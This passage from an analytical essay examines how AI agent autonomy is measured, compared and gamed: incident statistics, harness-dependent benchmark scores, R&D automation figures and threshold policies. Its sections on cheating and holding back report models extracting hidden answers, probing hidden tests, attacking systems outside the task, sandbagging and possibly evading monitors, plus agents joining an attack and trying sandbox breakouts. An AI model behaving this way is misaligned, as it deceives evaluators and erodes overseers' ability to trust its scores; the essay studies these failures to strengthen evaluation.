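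The developers would then report exposure in enough detail to show how much opportunity each system had to cause an incident. A million runs in a sealed sandbox are not comparable to a million runs with internet access and stored passwords. The number of agents launched with each model is also needed to interpret the 95% attributed to the research model in the Hugging Face attack. If about 665 of the 700 attackers used that model and 35 used GPT-5.6 Sol, the research model looks 19 times as dangerous. That would be right if OpenAI had launched equal numbers of agents with each model. But if it had launched 19,000 with the research model and 1,000 with Sol, 3.5% of each group would have joined the attack.

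The study should compare models at the same permission level, because developers may put tighter limits on models they consider dangerous. Here is an invented example with a million runs for each model:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with narrow permissions | 200,000 | 900,000 |
| Incidents | 2 | 27 |
| Runs with broad permissions | 800,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents | 80 | 30 |
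| Total incidents | 82 | 57 |

The stronger model has fewer incidents in total, but its incident rate is three times the weaker model's both with narrow permissions (3 per 100,000 runs compared with 1) and with broad ones (30 compared with 10). A regulator who saw only the totals would wrongly conclude that greater ability made agents safer.

With several models and permission levels, the researchers could fit a standard formula for counts:

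log(expected incidents) = log(runs) + a + b × log₂(h) + c × permissions + d × propensity

Here h is the time horizon, and b shows how much the incident rate changes each time the horizon doubles. With natural logarithms, a b of 0.2 would mean an increase of about 22% per doubling (e^0.2 = 1.22). If b is close to zero, the time horizon adds little predictive information beyond permissions and propensity. The researchers should also fit the formula without the propensity term. If greater ability makes agents more persistent, and persistence leads to more attempts, including propensity would hide part of the effect of ability.

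They would have to test the formula on incidents that were not used to fit it. They could estimate a, b, c and d from the first six months, then predict incidents in the next six, preferably at another developer. IT Brief UK describes a weaker test, in which OpenAI replayed a small set of cases where a model had misbehaved and found that its revised safeguards caught far more of the actions. This shows that the safeguards work better on known failures, but it is much weaker evidence about new ones, particularly if OpenAI used the same cases to design the safeguards.

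The number of incidents limits what such a study could find. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one group of agents has twice the incident rate of another, with equal exposure and the usual 5% error rate, researchers would need about 70 incidents. If the safer group had Anthropic's rate of about 4 per 100,000, that would take roughly 550,000 runs in each group, and more as developers add safeguards that make incidents rarer. A large developer could easily supply that many runs, but the 70 incidents would have to be independent, and four of Anthropic's six break-ins came from the same test scenario.

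Developers could get more data by counting each time an agent tries a password it was not given or tries to break out of its sandbox, whether or not it succeeds. Such attempts preceded the Hugging Face breach by two months. The researchers would still need to show that models with more blocked attempts go on to have more serious incidents, because an agent that often makes such attempts might never do anything worse.

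An outside team should run the study, since developers benefit if their own scores look reliable. The team would need access to the records and freedom to publish totals even if they embarrass the company. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, although the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also had too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time. A study of millions of runs would also have to use AI for the analysis, so people should recheck a random sample of its classifications, including runs in which it found nothing wrong.

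## Whether scores can be compared across systems and developers

A study of incidents at several developers would need scores that mean the same thing at each one. Even the same model can get very different scores on the same test when it is run with different harnesses. In September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

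### One model and two harnesses

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. During a game, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which summarises a long conversation so that the model can continue.

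The model, the games and the scoring rule were the same in both cases. The two headline scores do differ in one other respect, because Astra got 62.7% at the "max" reasoning setting and 99.9% at "high". ARC Prize also published the scores and costs for matching settings (the costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
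|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% for $26,000 | 98.6% for $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% for $41,000 | 99.9% for $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,000 | 98.0% for $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% for $50,000 | 96.7% for $23,000 |

At "max", changing the harness added 36 points. With the Provider Adapter, going from no reasoning to "max" added only 2.

OpenAI had described the likely cause in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test itself and had an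 interest in the result, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

Astra's two scores are useful for different purposes. Its 62.7% can be compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, because all three models were tested under the same conditions. The 99.9% is more useful to customers who will use OpenAI's context management, and to developers checking a danger threshold, because an attacker would use the better harness. It is a mistake to compare that 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which was measured under different conditions. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison, as many others did.

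A shared harness isn't necessarily neutral, though. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more on the Standard harness than one that writes good notes. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. This is a vendor's own result, but if it holds up, Astra and Opus 5 score nearly the same when each has a harness that suits it. Both would then be near the maximum score, and the test could not show which was better.

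### Budgets and scoring rules

The budget per task can also change how systems rank. Suppose agent A completes 40% of tasks with a budget of $10 per task and 45% with $1,000, while agent B completes 30% and 70%. A ranks higher at $10, and B ranks higher at $1,000. In a July note on capability metrics, METR (2026) therefore treats a score as a curve of performance against spending. A single score is enough only if the curve flattens at a reasonable cost.

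METR's original time-horizon study gave models enough tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) for their performance to plateau. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute capped models at 2.5 million tokens because without the cap they succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. Both results are in hours, but the institute measured its horizon under a tight token limit.

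A reasoning setting does not fix the cost of a run either. On the Standard harness, Astra with no reasoning cost almost twice as much as Astra at "max" and scored lower.

The scoring rule can make an even larger difference. *Understanding AI Benchmarks*, a personal blog post, describes two rules with confusingly similar names. An agent passes a task under pass@k if it succeeds at least once in k attempts, and under pass^k only if it succeeds every time. If an agent has an independent 70% chance of succeeding on each attempt, its pass@3 is 97% and its pass^3 is 34%.

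### How far AI does its developers' research

Comparison is harder still when each developer reports a different quantity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have each published a measure of how much of their own technical work AI does:

| | Anthropic's R&D Automation Index | OpenAI's "automated research intern" | Google's code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | 26% in August 2026 | Reached in September 2026 | More than 25% in October 2024 |
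| Unit | Work that Claude "leads" | Research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days | New code that AI generates |
| Denominator | Anthropic's AI research and development | None, because it is a milestone | All new code at Google |
| Judge | Anthropic's own models | OpenAI, by its own measurements | Google, whose engineers review and accept the code |

Google's figure, which comes from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is too old to describe the company now, but it is still a good example of this type of figure.

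Anthropic's index uses a scale from Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which lists more than sixty research tasks and rates how far AI automates each. At level 3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and puts the pieces together. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. At level 5, AI does the task with little or no human involvement. An engineer who corrected an agent five times could plausibly rate the task level 3 or level 4, and Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

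Anthropic's result depends heavily on where a judge draws the line between levels 3 and 4. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that over 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4 and none was at level 5, so at least 64% was at level 3. If a more generous judge moved a quarter of the level 3 work to level 4, the share at level 4 would rise from 26% to 42%. Anthropic could test this by asking people outside the company to rate a sample of the same records without seeing Claude's ratings.

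Mint gives the 26% as a share of "work", which could mean tasks or hours. Suppose Claude leads 26 of 100 tasks, and those 26 take an hour each while the other 74 take five hours each. Claude then leads 26% of the tasks but only about 7% of the hours.

OpenAI's milestone doesn't specify what share of the company's research its agents must do, so they could meet it while doing 5% or 50%. The success rates OpenAI publishes for tasks that staff delegate don't show the share either. The definition also assumes human direction, so meeting it wouldn't necessarily count as level 4 on Anthropic's scale.

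Code share, the proportion of merged code that AI writes, is a narrower measure than Anthropic's index. TNW's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a code share about three times the share of work that Claude leads. The two figures are a few months apart, but they don't conflict. A company where AI writes nearly all the code while people direct every step would rank at the top on code share but score close to zero on Anthropic's index.

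Producing more code does not speed up research proportionally. TNW reports that reviewing code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. If writing code takes 40 of every 100 hours of research and AI makes the writing eight times faster, the total falls to 65 hours, so research becomes only about 1.5 times faster.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes other indicators, including the capital share of research spending, which is roughly the part spent on computing and equipment instead of people. A company could calculate this from its accounts without deciding who "led" a task. But the share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so it would need to be used alongside a measure of the work itself.

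### Testing every system under the same rules

The most direct solution is for one evaluator to run all the systems itself. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, did this with Astra and found a much smaller advance than the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the company's Intelligence Index, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

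If the harness, budget and scoring are fixed, a difference in scores is much more likely to come from the models. The evaluator also has less reason than a developer to favour one of them. However, someone still has to choose the rules, and a harness that isn't tailored to any particular model may be unlike anything customers use. ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses and clearly labels them. This seems the best compromise, although it doubles much of the work.

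Fixed rules also change before long. The day after it published Astra's result, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index with harder tasks and more private questions. To compare a new model with an old one, it has to rerun the old one on the new version, which is impossible if the developer has withdrawn that model.

### Linking different tests

When no evaluator has run every model on the same test, statistics can sometimes fill the gap. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Naam used to estimate time horizons, does this by means of models that took more than one test. It relies on item response theory, which examiners use to compare candidates who answered different questions. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of maths questions:

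success probability = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's curve.

Suppose one model scores 50% on test X and 27% on test Y, and a is 1 for both tests. Test Y is then one unit harder. A second model takes only test Y and scores 50%, so its ability is one unit higher than the first model's. We can then predict, without running it on test X, that it would score about 73% there.

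But the method needs several models that took both tests, because one isn't enough to estimate a. If a is actually 2 for test Y, the same scores put the models only half a unit apart, and the prediction for test X falls to 62%.

Linking uses existing results and can place a new model on the scale even if it has taken only some of the tests, but it reduces ability to one number. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with the arrival of reasoning models on three measures, two of them broad and one for maths, but not on a fourth, based on a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. An index that merged the four would hide this difference, and its growth rate would depend on how many tests of each kind it contained.

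The size of a point is also arbitrary. To match its main index, Epoch AI scaled its maths index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 scored 150. Lewis's objection to ratios between capability scores therefore applies here too.

Linking also can't make scores from different harnesses comparable. If someone treated Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores as success rates, with *a* equal to 1, the formula would give Astra two values more than six units apart. Different versions of the index pose a similar problem. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, reports that Anthropic's version includes internal tests, so its values need not match Epoch AI's, and outsiders can't recalculate them.

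### Comparing costs

Systems that use different amounts of computing can be compared in terms of money. In July, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The budget covers the agent's computing and any experiments it runs.

METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Contestants had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of them and had an AI model judge the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

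Six AI models then started from a record from March 2026, and each could spend up to $10,000. METR re-ran their solutions many times because training times vary by chance. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. GPT-5.5 found an improvement of about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 found one of about 1.5%. Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, at $3,300, the budget at which either the agent or a person would achieve an improvement of about 1.3%. The expected improvement from a person with $10,000 is about 4%.

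The result depends heavily on the price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The two models change places in the first row, although METR describes the ranking as roughly preserved. A company choosing between them would need a much better estimate of human costs than one based on two interviews and an AI judge. The harness also affects the result, because experiments made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs and METR thinks its agents ran those experiments inefficiently. The contest's maintainer would also have accepted only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

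The expenditure horizon improves on a time horizon by giving credit for partial progress and stating the budget. However, it works only for problems with a numerical goal and steady returns to effort. If other agents have already found the easy improvements, a new agent will look worse than it is. Once an agent beats people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon is undefined. In that case, METR suggests comparing the cost of reaching the same score. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR had not tested the newest models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

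The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if costs grow faster than task lengths, part of the apparent progress in time horizons comes from spending more on computing. Redwood Research estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen. That is reassuring for METR's standard tasks, but the NanoGPT result shows that agents can lose their cost advantage on a problem experts have already worked on for two years.

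### What a comparable report has to disclose

None of these methods works unless evaluators and developers say how they got their scores. A report that others can compare should include:

- **Model:** the exact version and reasoning setting, and whether customers can use them. TNW reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra changed Sol's score on a hacking test from 5.5% to 11.5%, a result from a setting that OpenAI doesn't sell.
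- **Harness:** its version, tools, instructions and internet access, and what the agent remembers between steps.
- **Budget:** limits on text, money, time and attempts, including the cost of experiments. METR would also tell the agent its budget and scoring rule, since both can affect its strategy. Results at several budgets are better than one.
- **Tasks:** how many there were, which version, whether the answers are public, and which tasks the evaluator left out. Two Stanford researchers found that Astra's system card didn't give the number of questions in an internal test of false statements.
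- **Scoring:** what counts as success, who or what judges it, and whether a person helped.
- **Human comparison:** who the people were, what they knew beforehand and what their time cost.
- **Uncertainty:** the number of runs and a confidence interval.
- **Shares of work:** whether the unit is tasks, hours or lines of code, what the total includes, and how often human raters agree with the judge.
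- **Changes:** what the developer altered after publication, and why. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI has proposed making this a norm, according to TNW.

Evaluators have adopted parts of this list. ARC Prize, for instance, publishes its testing code and policy and labels the harness for each result. Developers are less consistent. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that evidence on how far AI automates AI research depends almost entirely on companies' patchy, voluntary releases.

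A law requiring developers to publish their scores would help only if it also standardized the definitions, as California's disengagement reports showed. Regulators could start with Epoch AI's task list, require every developer to rate the same tasks, and have an outside team check a random sample of the records. The companies' percentages would still be rough, but they would measure the same thing.

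## How an autonomy metric can be gamed

A figure that every developer had to report would become a target for all of them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it to steer the economy. People now usually state Goodhart's law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down* points out that social scientists were discussing the problem in the 1970s, long before AI models began to exploit the programs that score them.

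Autonomy metrics can be gamed because a score can change while the ability behind it stays the same. A developer could raise its agent's time horizon by making the agent better at long projects, or by making it better at METR's tasks and little else. A company that advertises its time horizon gains from a high score, but a company may want a low score if it has promised expensive safeguards for time horizons above 24 hours. The model being tested, the developer that trains it, or whoever decides what the metric counts can distort the score.

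### Models that cheat

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any public model it had run on the same harness.

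The result depends almost entirely on what METR does with those runs. The last column applies the invented 24-hour threshold from earlier:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 24-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
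| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – | Above |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, which is more than 16 months of progress at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months.

Suppose an agent attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The right figure is the rate the agent would have reached without being able to cheat. That could be 70% if it cheats to save effort, or 30% if it cheats only when it is stuck. Dropping the runs assumes that they would have succeeded as often as the others, which is unlikely if agents cheat mostly on tasks they find hard.

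METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of what Sol can do. The lowest depends on catching the cheating and counting every caught run as a failure. Dropping those runs instead left no data for several informative long tasks. The highest is far beyond the range the test can measure, since only five of METR's 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

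METR usually counts detected cheating as failure, so a model scores lower when it is caught cheating on tasks it could have solved honestly. A developer that wanted to stay below a threshold would therefore benefit from a model that cheats often and is easily caught.

Sol seems to be an extreme case. *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* (Smith) puts GPT-5.4's time horizon at 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours if cheating counts as success. The second figure is 2.3 times the first, a difference about as large as the other errors in a time horizon. The source is an AI-generated news item, so its figures need checking against METR's own data.

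The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes attempted to cheat in cybersecurity tests. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task, including the computer they were running on. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 14.1% of runs, and ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats its results as lower bounds because its monitoring can miss cases. More capable models did not cheat more often, so an evaluator can't use a model's capability to estimate how much cheating affected its score.

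### Models that hold back

A model may also deliberately do worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. It might do this if, for example, something in its training or instructions suggested that a high score would lead to restrictions. Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as invented company names, unusually tidy instructions or a file that looks like a scoring program. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, could pick up these clues and sandbag, which would invalidate a test of autonomy. It could also behave better than usual, which would invalidate a propensity test.

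Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect than cheating because an agent that fails on purpose can look just like one that lacks the ability, while extracting a hidden answer usually leaves a trace in the record of the run. Evaluators therefore search the model's written reasoning for signs of intent. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning that helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely and also caught many cases of cheating.

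The evidence on Sol is less clear. Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without saying so, a possibility OpenAI raises in its documentation. METR did see Sol reason a good deal about the test environment.

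METR's post on Sol gives no rate of deliberate underperformance, and a search of the models' reasoning could only measure the cases they write down. If reviewers read 1,000 runs and find none, the 3/n rule used for self-driving cars gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the rate of openly stated underperformance. The rate of unstated underperformance could be much higher. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their reasoning, and there is no obvious reason they would be more open about failing on purpose.

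Comparing test scores with ordinary use is an indirect check for underperformance. A model that held back only in tests should do better at work than its scores predict. So far the evidence points the other way. Naam found that agents at OpenAI and Google did much worse on everyday tasks than benchmarks suggested. This is fairly weak evidence against large-scale underperformance, since everyday tasks are also messier than tests and so large a gap would hide a small amount of underperformance.

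Cheating and underperformance can also cancel each other out. Suppose a model can honestly solve 50 of 100 tasks. If it passes ten more through undetected cheating, it scores 60. If it fails ten on purpose, it scores 40. If it does both, it scores 50, the same as its honest score. An evaluator who suspects both but can't measure either doesn't know whether to adjust the score up or down. For a developer who uses a threshold, inflated scores cause false alarms and deflated scores cause missed dangers.

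### Developers that train for the test

*How to game the METR plot* explains how a developer could raise its model's time horizon without seeing any of METR's private tasks. Only 14 tasks fell in the range that separated the leading models in 2025, and METR had published the topic of each task in its main collection. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning projects, so a developer could write similar exercises, or buy them from a data company, and train its model on them.

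Solving one more of the 14 tasks raises the success rate by 7 percentage points. If the fitted curve depended on those tasks alone, with the slope of 0.6 used earlier, the horizon would rise by about 60%. METR's curve also uses shorter and longer tasks, so the real effect would be smaller, but solving one or two more tasks could still change which company appeared to be ahead.

*How to game the METR plot* argues that companies already train heavily on programming, machine learning and cybersecurity because customers pay for these skills, and it does not accuse any company of gaming the metric deliberately. OpenAI, for example, has openly aimed its Codex models at these skills. The time horizon then rises fastest for the kinds of work developers focus on most, and readers mistake this for general progress. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in its own data. The three measures on which progress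 sped up mostly covered programming and maths, which companies have targeted and where software can check the answers. Companies had focused less on the coding setup used in the fourth measure in recent training, but Epoch AI also had too little early data to be confident that progress there had not sped up.

METR's staff accepted part of the criticism. Replying to the post, a main contributor to the original paper listed the small number and narrow range of tasks among the top reasons people overrate time horizons. Another staff member rejected the claim that the fitted curve more or less guarantees an exponential trend, and showed that a different curve also produces one. It is also hard to attribute a trend that has lasted since 2019 to 14 tasks.

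METR has a more direct test for one kind of gaming, which is training on the public tasks. Such training should make a model do unusually well on those tasks, so its horizon should fall when METR leaves them out. Most models' horizons barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6's fell a lot, but this does not seem to come from such training. Anthropic denied training on the tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised the ones responsible for the drop. Opus 4.6 also failed every attempt at another public task that Opus 4.5 had never solved, which would be surprising if Anthropic had trained on the whole public collection.

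This is fairly good evidence that developers have not trained on METR's public tasks. It doesn't rule out the problem raised in *How to game the METR plot*, though. Training on similar cybersecurity contests would raise public and private scores together, so comparing them would not reveal it.

A developer that wants a low score has an easier job, because it can give the agent a small budget, a poor harness or careless instructions and then accurately report how the agent did. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness alone can change a score. METR's 2024 protocol guards against this by requiring evaluators to improve the agent's performance first, but someone has to check that they made a serious effort.

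### Choosing what to count

Whoever defines a metric can raise or lower it without saying anything false. The simplest way is to change the denominator. Suppose a company has 100 research tasks and gives 60 of them to agents, which succeed at 45, fail at 9 and leave 6 with no clear outcome. The company can say that agents complete 45% of its research tasks, 75% of the tasks they receive, or 83% of those with a clear outcome.

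Developers can also make a propensity figure look larger or smaller by choosing its unit. OpenAI replayed real coding tasks from its staff with Sol, and Transformer reports that in about 0.25% of them the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. A researcher who gives the agent 20 tasks a day would see this about once every 20 working days. If each task takes 50 actions, the rate is about one action in 20,000. Both figures describe the same behaviour, but they would probably lead a safety committee to different decisions.

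OpenAI published its agents' success rates by task length and by kind of work. A company that wanted to impress investors could have quoted only the high rate for monitoring training runs or, if it wanted to avoid regulation, only the low rate for writing the code that serves models.

The choice of dates matters most for growth rates. METR's January 2026 doubling times correspond to annual growth by a factor of about 3.6 since 2019, 7 since 2023 and 17 since 2024. METR published all three, but a headline usually gives only one. A company that chooses when to report can also wait for a good month, so figures published on a fixed schedule are more trustworthy.

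Finally, the result depends on which models it covers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses an estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models have been improving than they did before. He reports that adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to 1.9 times. He thinks that with public models alone, people could argue that there was one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Outsiders can't settle this, because only Anthropic can test its unreleased models or let others test them.

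Even a careful evaluator can introduce bias by choosing which results to publish. METR publishes a time horizon only when it considers the estimate reliable, and warns that its chart is not a complete record. In early September 2026 it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The policy is sensible, but heavy cheating might make an estimate too unreliable to publish. If METR withholds estimates for that reason, its chart would tend to leave out the models that cheat most.

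An organisation can make its autonomy metric harder to game by announcing the denominator, the dates and the rule for including models before it sees the results. It should also publish the raw counts, so that anyone who prefers another denominator can recalculate the figure.

### What the defences catch and miss

| Defence | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private tasks | Memorised answers | Practice on similar tasks, and cheating during the run |
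| Transcript review | Visible rule-breaking | Cheating that looks like honest work, and deliberate failure |
| Several scoring rules | Scores that depend on how evaluators treat cheating | Cheating that nobody detected |
| Independent testing | Half-hearted or selective testing by the developer | Whatever the evaluator can't see or can't publish |
| Rotating tests | Training on old tasks | Training on the same kind of work |

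Private tasks help prevent gaming only if they stay private. When METR tests an openly available model, it uses a hosting company that keeps none of the data. A closed model usually runs on its developer's own servers, so the developer receives every task in the test and METR has to trust it not to keep them. Keeping tasks private beforehand also doesn't stop a model from extracting hidden answers during a run, as Sol did.

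METR uses people, AI models and keyword searches to flag suspicious transcripts, and several people then check the flagged ones. A few missed cases can still matter. Suppose 140 of 1,000 runs succeed by cheating and reviewers catch 90% of them. The 14 they miss would raise the overall success rate by only 1.4 percentage points. But if all 14 were on METR's five longest tasks, they would make up nearly half of the 30 runs on those tasks and could change the time horizon a lot.

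Asking a model about its own cheating is a poor substitute for reading its transcripts. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time. AISI reads transcripts by hand for all the capability results it publishes, and says that to the best of its knowledge it has missed no cheating, but it can't rule out cheating that its reviewers failed to recognise. For the same reason, a fall in detected cheating could mean either that models cheat less or that reviewers miss more of it. METR found it reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, and said it might worry more about a later model that showed much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

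Reporting several scoring rules takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator only has to recalculate the score. If a model is on the same side of a threshold under all of them, how the evaluator scores detected cheating doesn't affect the decision. If the result depends on the rule, as it does for Sol at 24 hours, the developer should treat the test as inconclusive and use other evidence or install the safeguard. It should commit to this in advance, because otherwise it could pick the rule that gives the result it wants.

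Independent testing removes the developer's most obvious opportunities to game a metric, but outside evaluators still depend on the developer for access. METR tested Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI to review and approve its post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on non-public information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. More access does not necessarily solve this dependence, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

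METR also argues that ordinary pre-release tests cannot show whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. Evaluators who work inside the company might get that access. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to some form of this arrangement. Its value will depend on what the evaluators can see and publish.

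Rotating tests is the most expensive defence. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that METR has to build longer tasks anyway, because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. That implies more than $300 an hour. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, the work would cost $160,000, though specialists who can do such tasks are unlikely to accept that rate.

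New tasks also make it harder to compare new models with old ones, as GPT-5's jump under Time Horizon 1.1 showed. An evaluator can reduce the problem by replacing only part of the suite at a time and running a few older models on the new tasks. If a new model does much better than older ones on the retained tasks but not on the replacements, its developer may have trained it on the old tasks.

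## What autonomy figures have changed in release and policy decisions

Even a score that is well protected from gaming matters only if it changes what somebody does. The best-documented case is Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up the company's own research. Anthropic set the threshold in advance, its models came close to it in 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks at the company examining the evidence.

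### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic reaches the threshold when AI has doubled the overall pace of progress in AI capabilities, so that the company makes two years of progress in one year. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

The 2025 version of the policy tied the threshold to effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, so two years of progress in a single year meant growth of about 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. A doubling in the pace of capability progress is closer to what people worry about, but it leaves more room to argue about which capabilities to measure and which earlier period to compare them with.

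By early 2026, Anthropic had found it hard to judge how much research its models could do. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Claude Opus 4.6 and its predecessors had saturated most of the company's autonomy tests. Anthropic's February risk report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to show that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Even if all 16 had agreed that it could not, up to 17% of Anthropic's researchers could have disagreed (at 95% confidence, assuming a random sample).

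METR (2026) found that Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6. The test score was one input to METR's judgement, which came months after the model's release.

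### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a true factor above 2 plausible. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

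The central estimate of 1.97 is about 1.5% below the threshold, so "not yet" is correct if the central estimate decides. But nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely, and someone who read only the public report would not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

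The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, left open whether the threshold had been crossed. Mowshowitz gives its estimate as a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with either answer. Anthropic said only that it "may imminently" cross the threshold.

### METR's investigation

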